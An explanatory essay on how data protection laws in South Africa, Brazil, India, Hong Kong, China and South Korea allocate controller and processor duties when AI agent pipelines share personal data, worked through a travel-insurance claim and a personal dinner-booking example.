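# Data Protection Laws Outside Europe and AI Agents That Share Personal Data

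## What an agent pipeline does with personal data, and how the laws divide responsibility

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Most such laws distinguish the organisation that decides why and how to use the information from those that handle it on its behalf, and place most of the duties on the one that decides. An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using outside services. When the task concerns a person, those steps pass the person's data between companies, some of which have never dealt with each other.

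South Africa has the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), Brazil has the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD, the general data protection law) and India has the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act). South Korea, China, Hong Kong, Australia and California also have data protection laws, and the laws differ on several points. None of these legislatures had autonomous agents in mind when it divided responsibility for personal data.

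### How an agent moves data around

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, ask a hospital for an invoice or pay a claim. An agent adds a program around the model. The program sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it may call and whatever information the task needs. The model returns either an answer or a request to call a tool, giving the tool's name and inputs. The program makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

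The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to send the material again at every round. If a task takes seven rounds, a medical report that was there at the start goes to the model provider seven times. Some providers avoid this resending by storing a copy of the conversation on their own servers. The model also writes the inputs for each tool call from all the material it has been sent, so any part of a customer's file can end up in a request to a search engine. The loop does not separate the facts a tool needs from the rest unless a developer adds a step to do so.

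Many agents also have a memory, where the program saves notes from one task and searches them at the start of the next. Developers usually log every call so they can find out why an agent went wrong, and the logs hold the same personal data as the calls. An agent may also hand part of the job to another agent, which runs its own loop with its own model, tools and memory. The first agent usually receives only the reply. An agent pipeline is a task that one or more agents carry out like this, often across several companies. A hop occurs each time one party in the pipeline passes personal data to another.

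Counting hops misses changes to the data itself. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish seven states of information in such a system: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They argue that older data governance dealt with collection, and that each change of state reopens questions about accuracy, legal basis and retention. These categories are their own working vocabulary, but inference raises those questions whether or not one adopts them. A model that reads a medical report and notes a probable pre-existing condition has produced new information about the patient, which the patient never supplied and which may be wrong.

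### A travel claim in five hops

Suppose a travel insurer sells cover in South Africa, Brazil and India, through a local company in each. A customer breaks a hip on holiday in Turkey, spends six days in a private hospital and files a claim in the insurer's app. The claim contains the customer's name, passport number and bank account details, and the hospital's medical report in Turkish. The insurer's agent checks the claim and proposes a decision. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes.

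| Hop | Recipient | What passes | Who picked the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The platform that hosts the agent | The whole claim file | The insurer |
| 2 | A model provider in the United States | The whole file at every round, plus each tool's results | The insurer, or the platform for it |
| 3 | A translation tool from a public registry | The medical report, with the patient's name on it | The agent |
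| 4 | The hospital's own agent | Name, passport number and dates of stay; medical details come back | The customer, in effect, by going to that hospital |
| 5 | A store for memory and logs | A summary of the claim, the model's inferences, a record of every call | The insurer, or the platform for it |

Hops 1 and 2 look like ordinary cloud computing, except for how often the same report crosses the border. Hop 3 is more unusual because the agent sent the report to a company that nobody at the insurer had heard of. The agent needed a translation from Turkish, so it searched a public registry, a directory where developers list tools with short descriptions that agents can read, and chose one of the results. The only contract, if there is one, is the standard terms for anyone who calls the service. The tool provider may also pass the report to a model provider, and that transfer would be invisible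 to both the insurer and its agent.

At hop 4, data moves in both directions. The insurer's agent asks the hospital's agent to confirm the dates and the bill, and the hospital's agent may send back the full discharge summary, which then enters the conversation and goes to the model provider with the next round. At hop 5, data outlasts the task. A note about a broken hip, saved to help with this claim, is still stored when the same customer asks for a quote next year.

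### Who answers for the data

The controller decides why and how to process personal data. The term is "responsible party" in South African law, "controlador" in Brazilian law, "data fiduciary" in Indian law and "data user" in Hong Kong law. In the travel claim the insurer is clearly the controller, since it chose to settle claims and to use an agent for the work. A processor (an "operator" in South Africa, an "operador" in Brazil) handles personal data on a controller's behalf, as the hosting platform does here. A sub-processor is another company that a processor brings in to do part of the work. Joint controllers are two or more parties that decide together why and how to process data. The data subject, or "data principal" in India, is the person the data is about. In South Africa a company can also be a data subject.

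The agent itself holds none of these roles, because under both the Government Gazette's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013) and the Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), only persons can hold them, meaning human beings and various kinds of legal body. Both Acts count sending data to someone else as "processing", and neither exempts it because software did the sending. The Indian definition of "automated" covers any digital process that can operate automatically "in response to instructions given or otherwise", and "or otherwise" leaves room for a system that works out its own steps.

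The laws assign responsibility by role. Section 8 of POPIA requires the controller to ensure that processing meets the Act's conditions, both when it decides the purpose and means and during the processing. Section 8(1) of the DPDP Act makes the controller responsible for its processor's work as well as its own, "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary". An Indian insurer therefore cannot transfer that responsibility to the platform by contract, although it can try to recover its losses from the platform afterwards.

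Two rules apply at every hop. First, the controller needs a legal basis, which is a ground the law accepts for processing the data. Section 11 of POPIA lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract with the data subject, and the controller's legitimate interests. The DPDP Act is narrower and allows only consent or a closed list of uses, such as a medical emergency, employment, or a purpose for which the person volunteered the data. The second rule is purpose limitation, which bars using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible or unrelated one. The insurer collected the medical report to settle a claim. If it then used the report to price next year's policy, or if the translation company trained a product on it, someone would have to show that the new use was compatible with the original purpose or find a new legal basis for it.

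The distinction between controller and processor spread from European law. The European Community's 1995 data protection directive required a contract under which the processor acted only on the controller's instructions. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied in the European Union since 2018, kept the distinction, and legislators elsewhere adopted it under other names. It closely fits outsourcing, as the examples in the Indian texts show. In the Act, a telecom company hires a firm to email its phone bills. In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), a company engages a cloud service provider to host customer records. In both examples, the controller knows the processor and has given it a defined job.

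The hosting platform fits that description, and the model provider mostly does too. The translation tool at hop 3 does not, because nobody at the insurer selected the company and the only instruction it received was a request that a model wrote. The hospital fits badly because it keeps patient records for its own purposes and takes no orders from an insurer.

### The state of the three laws

South Africa's Parliament passed POPIA in 2013, and the government brought it into force in stages. The definitions and the provisions creating the Information Regulator took effect on 11 April 2014. Nearly everything else followed on 1 July 2020, with a year's grace for organisations to comply. A provision on processing that needs the regulator's prior authorisation took effect on 1 February 2022. The Information Regulator also has functions under the country's access-to-information law.

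Brazil's LGPD dates from August 2018. Most of it has applied since September 2020, and the penalties since August 2021. The regulator is the Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD). A provisional measure of September 2025 turned it into an agency with the same initials.

India's DPDP Act is not yet fully in force. Parliament passed it in August 2023, but it had no effect until the government named dates, and the Rules of 13 November 2025 set three of them. The rules on the new regulator, the Data Protection Board of India, applied at once. The rule on registering consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent in one place, takes effect after a year. The rules on notices, security, breach reports, transfers abroad and individual rights take effect after eighteen months. PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a government explainer, calls the notification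 the "full operationalisation" of the Act, which overstates the case, since the same document describes the eighteen-month phase-in. *A New Dawn*, by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, explains that section 43A of the Information Technology Act, 2000 and the 2011 rules on sensitive personal data remain in force until the government repeals them at the eighteen-month mark, so they still apply to an insurer running the claims agent in India today.

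The ministry considered a faster timetable. According to Mondaq's *MeitY signals a sharper turn in India's data protection rollout*, officials at a closed-door meeting on 22 January 2026 proposed enforcing some rules immediately, including rule 15, on transfers out of India, and the power in rule 23 to call for information. Other provisions would have taken effect after three or twelve months. KNN's *DPDP Act Compliance Timeline For Major Data Fiduciaries May Be Cut* (2026), citing a Business Standard report, described a possible cut from eighteen months to twelve for "significant data fiduciaries", the controllers to which the government assigns extra duties.

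Twelve months ran out in November 2026, and the main duties did not start. Registration of consent managers began on 13 November, as scheduled in the Rules. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, reports that the duties on notice and breach reporting, along with penalties, start on 13 May 2027. Mohan (2026), in *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test*, published in Business Standard on 29 November, also expects full enforcement in May 2027. An October 2026 order dealt with consent for children and people with disabilities and with data audits (India Briefing, *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*, 2026). So the original timetable seems to have held for the main duties. A company that sends personal data out of India would still do well to check the Gazette for rule 15,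 which was on the January list.

The regulator may not be ready. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, but it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, an official told the Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Prospective consent managers can now apply to the Board for registration, although it has no members. The Act could also change. In October 2026 an association of 21 news outlets challenged it in the Supreme Court. The minister rejected the complaint about press freedom but was open to amending the law, Kumar reports (*DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press*, 2026).

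### Which organisations abroad the laws reach

Whether POPIA applies depends on the controller. Section 3 covers processing "by or for" a controller domiciled in South Africa, or one domiciled elsewhere that uses automated or other means in the country, unless those means are used only to forward information through the country. The American model provider handles the claim file for the South African insurer, so the Act still covers that processing wherever the servers are.

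A recipient abroad that begins to use the data for itself may fall outside the Act. If the translation company keeps the medical report to improve its product, it becomes a controller, but it is domiciled elsewhere and perhaps has no equipment in South Africa, so section 3 as worded may not cover it. The same could be true of a foreign insurer that sells to South Africans over the internet. Much would depend on whether a customer's phone counts as "means" that the insurer uses in the country. European regulators read similar words in the 1995 directive to include cookies on a user's computer, but a South African court would not have to follow them.

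Brazil's law applies more broadly. Under Article 3 of the LGPD, in the updated text published by the Câmara dos Deputados (2018), the law applies wherever the organisation is headquartered and wherever the data is held, if the processing takes place in Brazil, if it aims to offer goods or services to people in Brazil or to process their data, or if the data was collected in Brazil. Data counts as collected in Brazil if the person was there at the time. When a customer files the claim from a hospital bed in Turkey, the data doesn't meet that last condition, but the law still covers the insurer's work because the insurer processes the claim in Brazil and sells to people there.

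It is less clear whether Brazil's law covers the hospital. Once the patient has flown home, the hospital's agent is answering questions about someone in Brazil, and a regulator could argue that this brings the hospital under the law. The hospital would reply that its activity was treating a patient in Turkey. Article 4 also exempts data that comes from abroad and is not shared with Brazilian parties, if the country of origin protects it adequately. That exemption matters to a Brazilian tool provider that handles foreign files and returns them.

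Section 3 of India's Act covers processing of digital personal data inside the country, and processing abroad in connection with any activity related to offering goods or services to people in India. The model provider's work on an Indian customer's claim seems to meet that description, because the insurance is the service on offer, though the Act holds the insurer responsible. A Turkish hospital that advertises hip surgery to patients in India is probably covered for those patients, but one that only treated an injured tourist is not. Section 17 relieves Indian companies of most duties when they process the data of people outside India under a contract with a foreign client, which is the usual position of an Indian tool provider in someone else's pipeline.

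The Indian Act also does not apply to personal data that people have themselves made public, which an agent with a search tool will quickly come across. The Act's own illustration is a blogger who posts personal details on social media. If the insurer's agent looks up the customer's publicly posted holiday photographs to check the story about the hip, the Act does not cover them. POPIA's exclusions, in sections 6 and 7, contain no equivalent, so the same search by the South African company needs a legal basis like any other processing.

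## Deciding who the controller is

The insurer in the travel claim is responsible for the customer's data because it is the controller. Each law defines that role a little differently. The differences hardly matter when a company hires a firm to print its bills, but they matter when a program chooses who receives a medical report.

### How the laws word the test

POPIA's two-part test, as published in the Government Gazette, defines the controller as the person who "determines the purpose of and means for processing personal information", alone or in conjunction with others. The purpose is the reason for using the data, which here is to settle a claim. The means include which tools and data are used, for how long, and who can see the data. A processor handles the data for the controller "in terms of a contract or mandate" and does not come under the controller's direct authority. The insurer's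 own clerks do come under its direct authority, so they are not processors and have no separate role, and the insurer answers for what they do.

India uses nearly the same words. In the text on India Code, the government's database of statutes, the controller, or "Data Fiduciary", is whoever "determines the purpose and means of processing of personal data", alone or with others. Section 2, which contains the definitions, took effect on 13 November 2025, ahead of the main duties. A processor is "any person who processes personal data on behalf of a Data Fiduciary", in the copy on the legal search site Indian Kanoon. Unlike South Africa's definition, this one doesn't mention a contract, which is instead a separate duty of the controller under section 8(2). This small difference matters at hop 3.

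Article 5 of Brazil's LGPD defines the controller as the person responsible for decisions about the processing, and the processor as the person who carries it out in the controller's name. The definition of controller mentions neither purpose nor means, and read literally it could cover any decision, even the choice of server. The regulator, ANPD, interprets it more narrowly in its non-binding *Guia Orientativo para Definições dos Agentes de Tratamento de Dados Pessoais* (2022), which reserves only the main decisions to the controller: the purpose, the kind of data and how long the processing lasts. A processor can choose the software and equipment, and work out the details of security, without becoming a controller. ANPD adds that other elements may be essential in a particular context.

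Hong Kong defines a data user as a person who "controls the collection, holding, processing or use" of the data, as quoted in guidance on agents from the office of the city's privacy commissioner (PCPD, 2026). Because the definition uses "or", control over storage alone would be enough. The ordinance excludes anyone who handles data solely on another's behalf and for no purpose of their own. Under Article 73 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), the controller, or "personal information handler", is an organisation or individual that independently decides the purpose and method of processing.

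| Law | Who is the controller | When two parties share the role |
|---|---|---|
| POPIA (South Africa) | Whoever determines the purpose and the means | "In conjunction with others" covers it, with no further rule |
| LGPD (Brazil) | Whoever takes the decisions on the processing | No definition, but Article 42 makes controllers directly involved in harmful processing jointly liable |
| DPDP Act (India) | Whoever determines the purpose and the means | "In conjunction with other persons" covers it, with no further rule |
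| PDPO (Hong Kong) | Whoever controls collection, holding, processing or use | Joint control and control in common both count |
| PIPL (China) | Whoever independently decides the purpose and method | Article 20 requires the parties to agree on their duties, but the person can make a request to any of them |

SCC Online's *Complex Processing Scenarios* (2024) points out that European law requires joint controllers to draw up an arrangement dividing their responsibilities, while the Indian Act has no such requirement and does not name joint controllers as a category. Brazil's law doesn't define them either, so the country's data protection authority, ANPD, worked out a test from European practice. Under this test, controllers are joint only if more than one of them has the power to decide about the processing, they have a mutual interest in it based on purposes of their own, and they take common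 or convergent decisions about its purpose and essential elements. Decisions converge when they are separate but complement each other so closely that the processing could not happen without both parties. If the parties' aims are different, each is a separate controller, even when they use the same dataset.

ANPD also assigns roles one operation at a time, so the same company can be a controller for one use of a file and a processor for another. The roles depend on who actually takes the main decisions, even if the contract labels the parties differently. *O controlador no Direito da Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (Vieira, 2026) describes a Lithuanian case about Karantinas, an app in which people in quarantine reported coronavirus symptoms. The contract made the national public health centre the controller and the company that built the app its processor. The Lithuanian authority accepted that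 the health centre had set the purpose, but found that both took decisions about the data, such as how to archive it or make it available. It treated them as joint controllers and fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. The investigation found that the app had collected data on 677 people.

This decision applied European law to a small app, and no court in the countries compared here has to follow it. But when a company builds claims agents for insurers and hard-codes which registry they search and how long the logs are kept, it makes much the same kind of decisions as the Lithuanian developer did.

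### The hops where the test works

The hosting platform at hop 1 is a processor. ANPD gives a similar example, in which a federal body buys an AI service to automate decisions over its database, and the supplier, which follows the instructions in the contract, is a processor. The model provider at hop 2 is also a processor as long as it only answers calls. If the platform rather than the insurer engaged it, the model provider is a sub-processor.

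The store for memory and logs at hop 5 is also a processor, though it fits the category less well. ANPD reserves the decision about how long to keep data to the controller, but in practice the platform's default setting often determines it. An insurer that accepts the default has arguably made the decision, but this is harder to argue if it never looked at the setting, and the platform may then have to explain why it chose that retention period.

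At hop 4 the hospital is a controller in its own right. ANPD uses a hospital as an example and treats it as the controller of its patient records. Spain's regulator, AEPD, describes almost exactly this hop in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). In its example, a health facility's agent contacts an insurer to pass on the details of expenses under a policy. AEPD classes that as a transfer from one controller to another, as it would be if two clerks had done it by telephone.

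The hospital and the insurer are better read as separate controllers for their records, because the hospital keeps the discharge summary to treat the patient and the insurer wants it to assess a claim. Joint control is arguable only for the matching of the bill. Both want the bill paid, and neither agent can complete the exchange without the other, which resembles ANPD's convergent decisions. The question would matter more in practice in China, where Article 20 requires joint controllers to agree on who does what, and two agents that first connected an hour ago would have no such agreement.

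Regulators differ on whether a company that handles a payment is a processor or a controller. In another ANPD example, an online bookshop takes payment through card companies, a fintech company and banks, and each of them is the bookshop's processor. In an example from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU regulators, an employer's payroll department sends salary details to a bank. As Vieira relays it, the bank is a controller because it decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep it. If the insurer's agent then pays the claim through a bank, the bank receives the customer's account details as a processor on ANPD's approach and as a second controller on the European one.

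### The company the agent picked

Hop 3 is the hard case. The insurer clearly determined the purpose, but it only let its agent search the registry, and the agent picked the translation company. It is therefore unclear whether the insurer also determined the means.

One answer is that the insurer chose its means when it chose the agent, because the agent is only equipment and its later actions were that equipment running. Section 3(4) of POPIA defines automated means as "any equipment capable of operating automatically in response to instructions given" for processing information. The Indian definition is wider because it includes the words "or otherwise".

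The two definitions support this argument less than they seem to. South Africa's applies only "for the purposes of this section", and section 3 covers when the Act applies, not who the controller is. India's helps to show that the steps an agent chooses for itself are processing, but it does not settle whose processing they are. The way the laws treat staff provides a better argument. ANPD holds an organisation responsible for what its employees do in its name, and the European board applies this even to a marketing department that chooses its audience and channels with considerable independence. If a clerk at the insurer had found the translation company in a directory, the insurer would clearly be the controller. The argument is, if anything, stronger for an agent. A clerk who copies files for a private business can become a controller herself, but an agent cannot, so either the insurer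 is the controller or nobody is.

Delegating the choice of tools does not usually shift control either. In another of ANPD's examples, two companies hire an agency to promote a cosmetic, and the agency selects the campaign's channels and tools. The agency remains a processor because it has no say in the final decision on the purpose or essential elements of the processing. AEPD reaches a similar result for AI agents. It treats them as a means of processing like any other and advises controllers to start from the roles that would exist without an agent. AEPD lists text translation among the services an agent might call. If the agent sends personal information to such a service as part of the controller's processing, the service is a processor.

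The opposing argument starts with the word "determine". The controller's duty under section 8 of POPIA begins "at the time of the determination of the purpose and means". In ordinary outsourcing, this happens around the time the parties sign the contract. Suppose the insurer set up its agent in March and the agent found the translation company in August. Nobody at the insurer could have checked that company's safeguards in March, because nobody knew it would be involved. So either the means were settled in August, with no human present, or the insurer settled them in March by choosing "whatever the agent finds", and it is a stretch to call that a determination of means.

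It also matters which means were open in March. The European board separates essential means, which the controller must decide, from non-essential ones, which a processor may choose. The board's list of essential means, as set out by Vieira, includes who should have access to the data. The choice of a particular piece of software is non-essential. Translation at hop 3 involved both kinds. If the insurer had installed a translation program on its own servers, that would have been only a choice of software. But the agent sent a medical report to an internet company, so it chose both the software and a recipient with a single tool call. ANPD's shorter list does not mention recipients, but it is open-ended, so a Brazilian regulator could treat the choice of recipient as essential or non-essential.

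The EU's AI Act expects those who deploy high-risk systems to use the supplier's information when they assess the effect on data protection. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that with agents it is difficult to specify in advance what personal data a system will process or for what purposes. The same difficulty arises under any law that expects a controller to have decided this beforehand.

Still, the agent's choice at run time does not settle whether the insurer is the controller. If the insurer did not determine the means, no other person did, since the translation company knew nothing of the claim until a file arrived. The insurer also set the purpose and gave its agent access to the registry. If a court found that the insurer was not the controller, the patient would have none. A regulator seems unlikely to accept "the software chose" as a defence from a company that had enabled the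 software to choose.

The agent's choice does more damage to the status of the translation company, and here the small differences in wording produce three different answers:

- **South Africa.** A processor must act under a contract or mandate. The registry's standard terms may supply a contract, or a lawyer could argue that the call was itself a mandate, which the company accepted by doing the work. If neither holds, the company is not a processor under POPIA, and as long as it only translates it isn't a controller either. The Act has no third category for it.
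- **India.** The company is a processor simply because it works on the insurer's behalf. The missing contract then becomes the insurer's own breach of section 8(2).
- **Brazil.** ANPD recommends a contract but accepts that the LGPD does not expressly require one. The company is a processor if it follows the insurer's instructions, and the only instruction is the text of the tool call.

An insurer can avoid most of this by how it sets up the agent. AEPD suggests a catalogue of approved services, so that the agent chooses only among companies the controller has vetted. PCPD suggests that a person keep the final say over high-stakes actions, such as sending personal data to third parties. With either measure, a person makes a decision before the data goes to another company, so "determines" has its ordinary meaning again. The drawback is that a claim in a language the catalogue does not cover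 has to wait for a person to handle it.

### When a provider uses the data for itself

Suppose the translation company also keeps the report and adds it to the documents it uses to improve its medical Turkish translation. The insurer asked only for a translation. The company decided to train a product, chose this report for the training, and set how long to keep it. Under every test above, those are a controller's decisions, so the company is a controller for the training. It remains a processor for the translation because each operation is assessed separately.

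A processor can become a controller without announcing it or having bad intent. In Hong Kong, a company avoids being a controller only while it has no purpose of its own for the data. ANPD similarly says that the bookshop's payment services may not use the data for purposes other than the bookshop's. Under the LGPD, a processor that ignores the controller's lawful instructions is also liable for harm as if it were a controller.

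The new controller needs its own legal basis for the training, even though it has never dealt with the patient. Since the report is about health, POPIA also generally bans the company from processing it unless an exception applies. If the company is abroad, it may fall outside the Act altogether. The insurer is in trouble too, because it appears to have disclosed a medical file to another controller. An Indian insurer could argue that section 8(1) makes it responsible only for work done on its behalf, which doesn't include training somebody else's product. This may be right about the training, but it doesn't excuse the insurer for sending the report without a contract.

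Many terms of service allow the provider to use inputs "to improve our services". If the insurer accepts such a term, the provider does not become a processor for its own training. Instead, the insurer has agreed to hand the data to a second controller and needs a justification for doing so. This is one reason Darapaneni and colleagues advise that a contract for an AI service specify whether the provider is a processor or an independent controller, and bar training on customer data, with a right to audit.

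Whether a model provider is a controller is less clear for security than for training. A provider may keep inputs for some weeks to detect abuse of its service, and could argue that this is part of running the service safely for the insurer. AEPD lists security, along with retraining, among the purposes that may be unrelated to the original controller's. It accepts that such further processing may be legitimate, but expects the controller to be diligent in finding out about it. Debugging raises the same problem, because an engineer at the platform may read the same logs to fix the insurer's agent, which is work for the insurer, or to design the next version of the product, which probably is not.

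Reuse at hop 2 would also matter more than reuse at hop 3, at least in the amount of data involved, because the model provider receives the whole claim and the translation company receives only one report.

The insurer and the model provider could become joint controllers. Suppose they agree to tune a model on past claims, which gives the insurer better decisions and the provider a product to sell to other insurers. Both have an interest in the same processing, each for its own reasons, and they chose its purpose together. That seems to meet all three of ANPD's conditions, and it resembles an ANPD example in which a parent company and its Brazilian subsidiary design a new service and become joint controllers of the data for it.

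Juta's *POPIA and AI* (2026), a newsletter from a South African legal publisher, warns controllers not to assume that POPIA stops applying once personal data has been absorbed into a model's parameters. It relies on the European Data Protection Board's view that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous has to be assessed case by case. POPIA's own test supports this caution, because information counts as de-identified only if no reasonably foreseeable method could identify the person again.

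### What regulators have said so far

PCPD published its guidance, *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI*, in August 2026. It states that agents "are not legal persons" and that organisations remain accountable as data users, under all six of the ordinance's data protection principles, for the data an agent collects, holds, processes or uses. The guidance also applies to individuals who act as data users.

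Most of the document is about risk. Under "function creep", PCPD warns that agents combine data from many sources and that some agentic systems may use the data to train language models, which could go beyond the purpose for which the data was collected. Using data for a new purpose requires the person's consent. An organisation that engages an outside vendor as a processor must use a contract or other means to make the vendor comply with retention and security requirements. PCPD also tells organisations to check the source of plugins, the add-ons that give an agent new abilities, before installing them. This advice assumes that a person installs them, and PCPD does not separately address agents that find a tool in a registry halfway through a task, as at hop 3, beyond recommending that a person approve transfers to third parties. PCPD states in its disclaimer that the guidance is advice,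 not law.

South Africa's regulator takes a similar position on AI in general. At a webinar in May 2026, Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the Information Regulator, argued that POPIA should remain the legal backbone of AI regulation and that AI-specific rules should add to it, not replace it. Juta reports that she called POPIA and AI "frenemies" because AI systems tend to need large collections of data, while POPIA permits only what is adequate, relevant and not excessive. She also criticised new laws and policies that mention POPIA in general terms without building privacy into what they regulate.

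She used the government's draft national AI policy as an example of what can go wrong. The government had withdrawn the draft, which reportedly cited sources that an AI system had made up. An insurer with a claims agent therefore has to work with POPIA's existing definitions. It cannot learn from a speech about AI as a whole whether a translation company without a contract is a processor.

South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), set up a consultative body of 37 experts on AI and privacy in 2026. According to DigitalToday, the body planned to shift policy's focus from data collection and training to "compound risks in service flows", and to have standards for agents ready in June. The standards were delayed, and by September the plan was for a guide to how agents handle personal data, due at the end of the year.

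Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, presented a survey to the body's second full meeting on 23 September. The news site iNews24 carried the results, in a report by 최 (2026), in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야"*. Over about a month and a half from July, Kim questioned 15 organisations, Korean and foreign, that develop or use AI. Their agents wrote software, searched internal documents and dealt with customers, among other jobs. The organisations could name more than one issue on which they found it uncertain how the rules apply:

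| Issue | Organisations out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The status of the parties and who bears responsibility | 8 |
| How far a user can hand their own authority to the AI | 7 |
| The purpose for which information that the AI generates or combines may be used | 6 |
| How long to keep conversation records and long-term memory, and when to destroy them | 6 |

The sample has only fifteen organisations, and the report does not explain how Kim chose them. The ranking could easily differ in another sample, and a gap of one or two answers is not meaningful. The more telling result is that about half of these organisations, which already work with agents and can presumably afford lawyers, could not say with confidence who holds which role.

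The survey also found that a person generally gives final approval for actions with large effects: payments, changes to personal data, sending data outside, and changes to access rights. Some organisations use a separate permissions system, rather than the model's own judgement, to decide whether the model may open or export personal data. So cases where an agent sends a medical report to a stranger without anyone's approval may be less common than the legal argument about such cases would lead one to expect, at least among organisations like these.

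*송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"* (안, 2026) reports that on 7 December PIPC's chairperson, Song Kyung-hee, told reporters the Korean guide would appear before the end of the month. Song said the guide would set out as clearly as possible what the existing Personal Information Protection Act covers. An agent should reach only the minimum information its instructions require, and when it connects to outside tools, one consideration is whether the company behind it took the safety measures required of a controller. Song also said that some of what agents do does not fit clearly under the existing system, and that further rules may have to follow.

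### Whether agents need a new legal role

Those who would keep the present roles argue that a controller is whoever decides, and that this has always included people who decide badly or leave the details to others. A deployer that switches on an agent is therefore the controller, and the person whose data leaked knows whom to complain to. PCPD's guidance rests on this argument, as does AEPD's advice to work out the roles as though no agent were there. Giving tool providers or agent developers their own status and share of the duties could make things worse, because every deployer would have another party to blame.

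PIPC itself is not sure that this is enough. In 2026 it began a reform of the country's whole privacy framework, with a task force from 30 July and a public consultation from 6 to 31 August. PIPC (2026) explains that Korean law grew out of the digital environment of more than thirty years ago, depends largely on consent, and requires a legal basis at each stage of processing. Agents are one of the four problem scenarios in its announcement. An agent works out its own workflow and might need new consent each time it deals with other agents or outside tools. PIPC concludes that this calls for "a new accountability structure for agentic AI" but does not say what the structure would be. The reform plan is due by the end of the year.

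Kim's proposals are more concrete, though he does not propose a new role. He wants the developer, the service operator and the outside tool provider to agree in advance on who is responsible for what, and he wants the guide to specify which tasks an agent may do without human approval. He also says regulators still have to discuss who counts as the controller when processing happens in a chain, and on what legal basis an agent may call an outside model or tool on its own initiative. He prefers principles that scale with a service's autonomy and risk to a single set of rules for every agent.

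Darapaneni and colleagues accept the first position, writing that under Indian law the agent is the controller's instrument and the controller is responsible for what it does. But they call this analysis "the simplest and the least adequate". It establishes who is liable for the processing, but not whether the agent had the authority to take the action, whether the action was proportionate, or whether anyone can undo it.

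That objection is fair, but it concerns what the insurer allowed the agent to do, not the list of roles. A new name for the agent or its developer would not settle whether the agent should have been able to send a medical report to an unknown company. The translation company that has no contract is a stronger case for changing the law, because POPIA's definitions may miss it entirely. A legislature could fix that without inventing a role by making the contract a duty instead of part of the definition of a processor, as India does. The Korean concern about consent at every step would be harder to fix this way, since it comes from how the law justifies each step and not from who is responsible for it.

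Korea's approach is unlikely to remain purely domestic. Song told reporters that hardly any of these services operate only in Korea, and that PIPC would consider how its rules fit with international ones as it writes them.

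## When an individual runs the agent

A person who runs an agent at home can often claim that doing so is a private matter, unlike an insurer settling claims. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes consumer agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which can research a flight, find the lowest fare and book it without supervision. Pickle, an agent from an American start-up with a Korean founder, launched in South Korea on 14 October 2026. It makes phone calls, books restaurants and shops online, according to 서 (2026), in *AI 에이전트 '피클', 탈퇴해도 개인정보 1년간 보관⋯개보위 "법 위반 소지 있어"*.

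Suppose a woman in Cape Town asks such an agent to arrange a birthday dinner for six friends. The agent reads her email and contacts to see who can come, then books a table. In an old email it finds that one friend has coeliac disease, and it gives the restaurant this information with the friend's name and number. The agent's supplier, a model provider and the restaurant now hold health information about someone who has never used the agent.

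### What the household exemptions cover

| Law | What it exempts |
|---|---|
| POPIA, section 6(1)(a) | Processing "in the course of a purely personal or household activity" |
| LGPD, Article 4 | Processing by a natural person for exclusively private and non-economic purposes |
| DPDP Act, section 3 | Processing by an individual for any personal or domestic purpose |
| PDPO (Hong Kong), section 52 | Data an individual holds only to manage personal, family or household affairs, or only for recreation |

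The woman herself is covered by any of these exemptions. None of them depends on whose data it is, so they cover her friend's illness as well as her own shopping list. There is a limit, at least in Europe, whose 1995 directive used the same phrase as POPIA. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had put details of her colleagues on a web page, including one colleague's foot injury, because publishing to an indefinite number of people was not a private activity. A South African court might well agree if the agent posted the guest list and the allergy on an open page, but telling one restaurant is very different from publishing them.

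In Brazil and India only a human being can claim the household exemption, so a company that supplies the agent cannot. POPIA's wording leaves more room because it describes the activity without mentioning who is processing. A supplier could argue that everything on its servers happens in the course of somebody's household activity. That argument would probably fail, because section 6(1)(c), on national security and crime, covers processing "by or on behalf of" a public body, and the household exclusion has no such words. Section 3(3) also requires courts to read the Act in line with its purpose of protecting privacy, and running an agent service for thousands of customers is a business.

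Suppose the woman also caters for weddings and uses the same mailbox for that. The definitions in the Government Gazette text treat a person who carries on a trade as a private body, "but only in such capacity". POPIA therefore governs what her agent does with her clients' addresses but not her friends' addresses. However, one search of the mailbox returns both, and the agent stores both in one memory. "Purely" in POPIA and "exclusively" in the LGPD suggest that mixed processing loses the exemption. India's wording contains neither word, so she could more easily argue there that the dinner is exempt.

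In Brazil, her catering clearly falls outside the exemption for personal use, which requires a non-economic purpose. Demarest's *Atuacao da ANPD* (2021), a law firm's review of the regulator's work, describes ANPD's January 2021 consultation on how the LGPD should apply to small firms, including individuals who process personal data for economic ends. A Brazilian caterer may qualify for the lighter rules that ANPD adopted for small organisations in 2022, but the law still applies to her.

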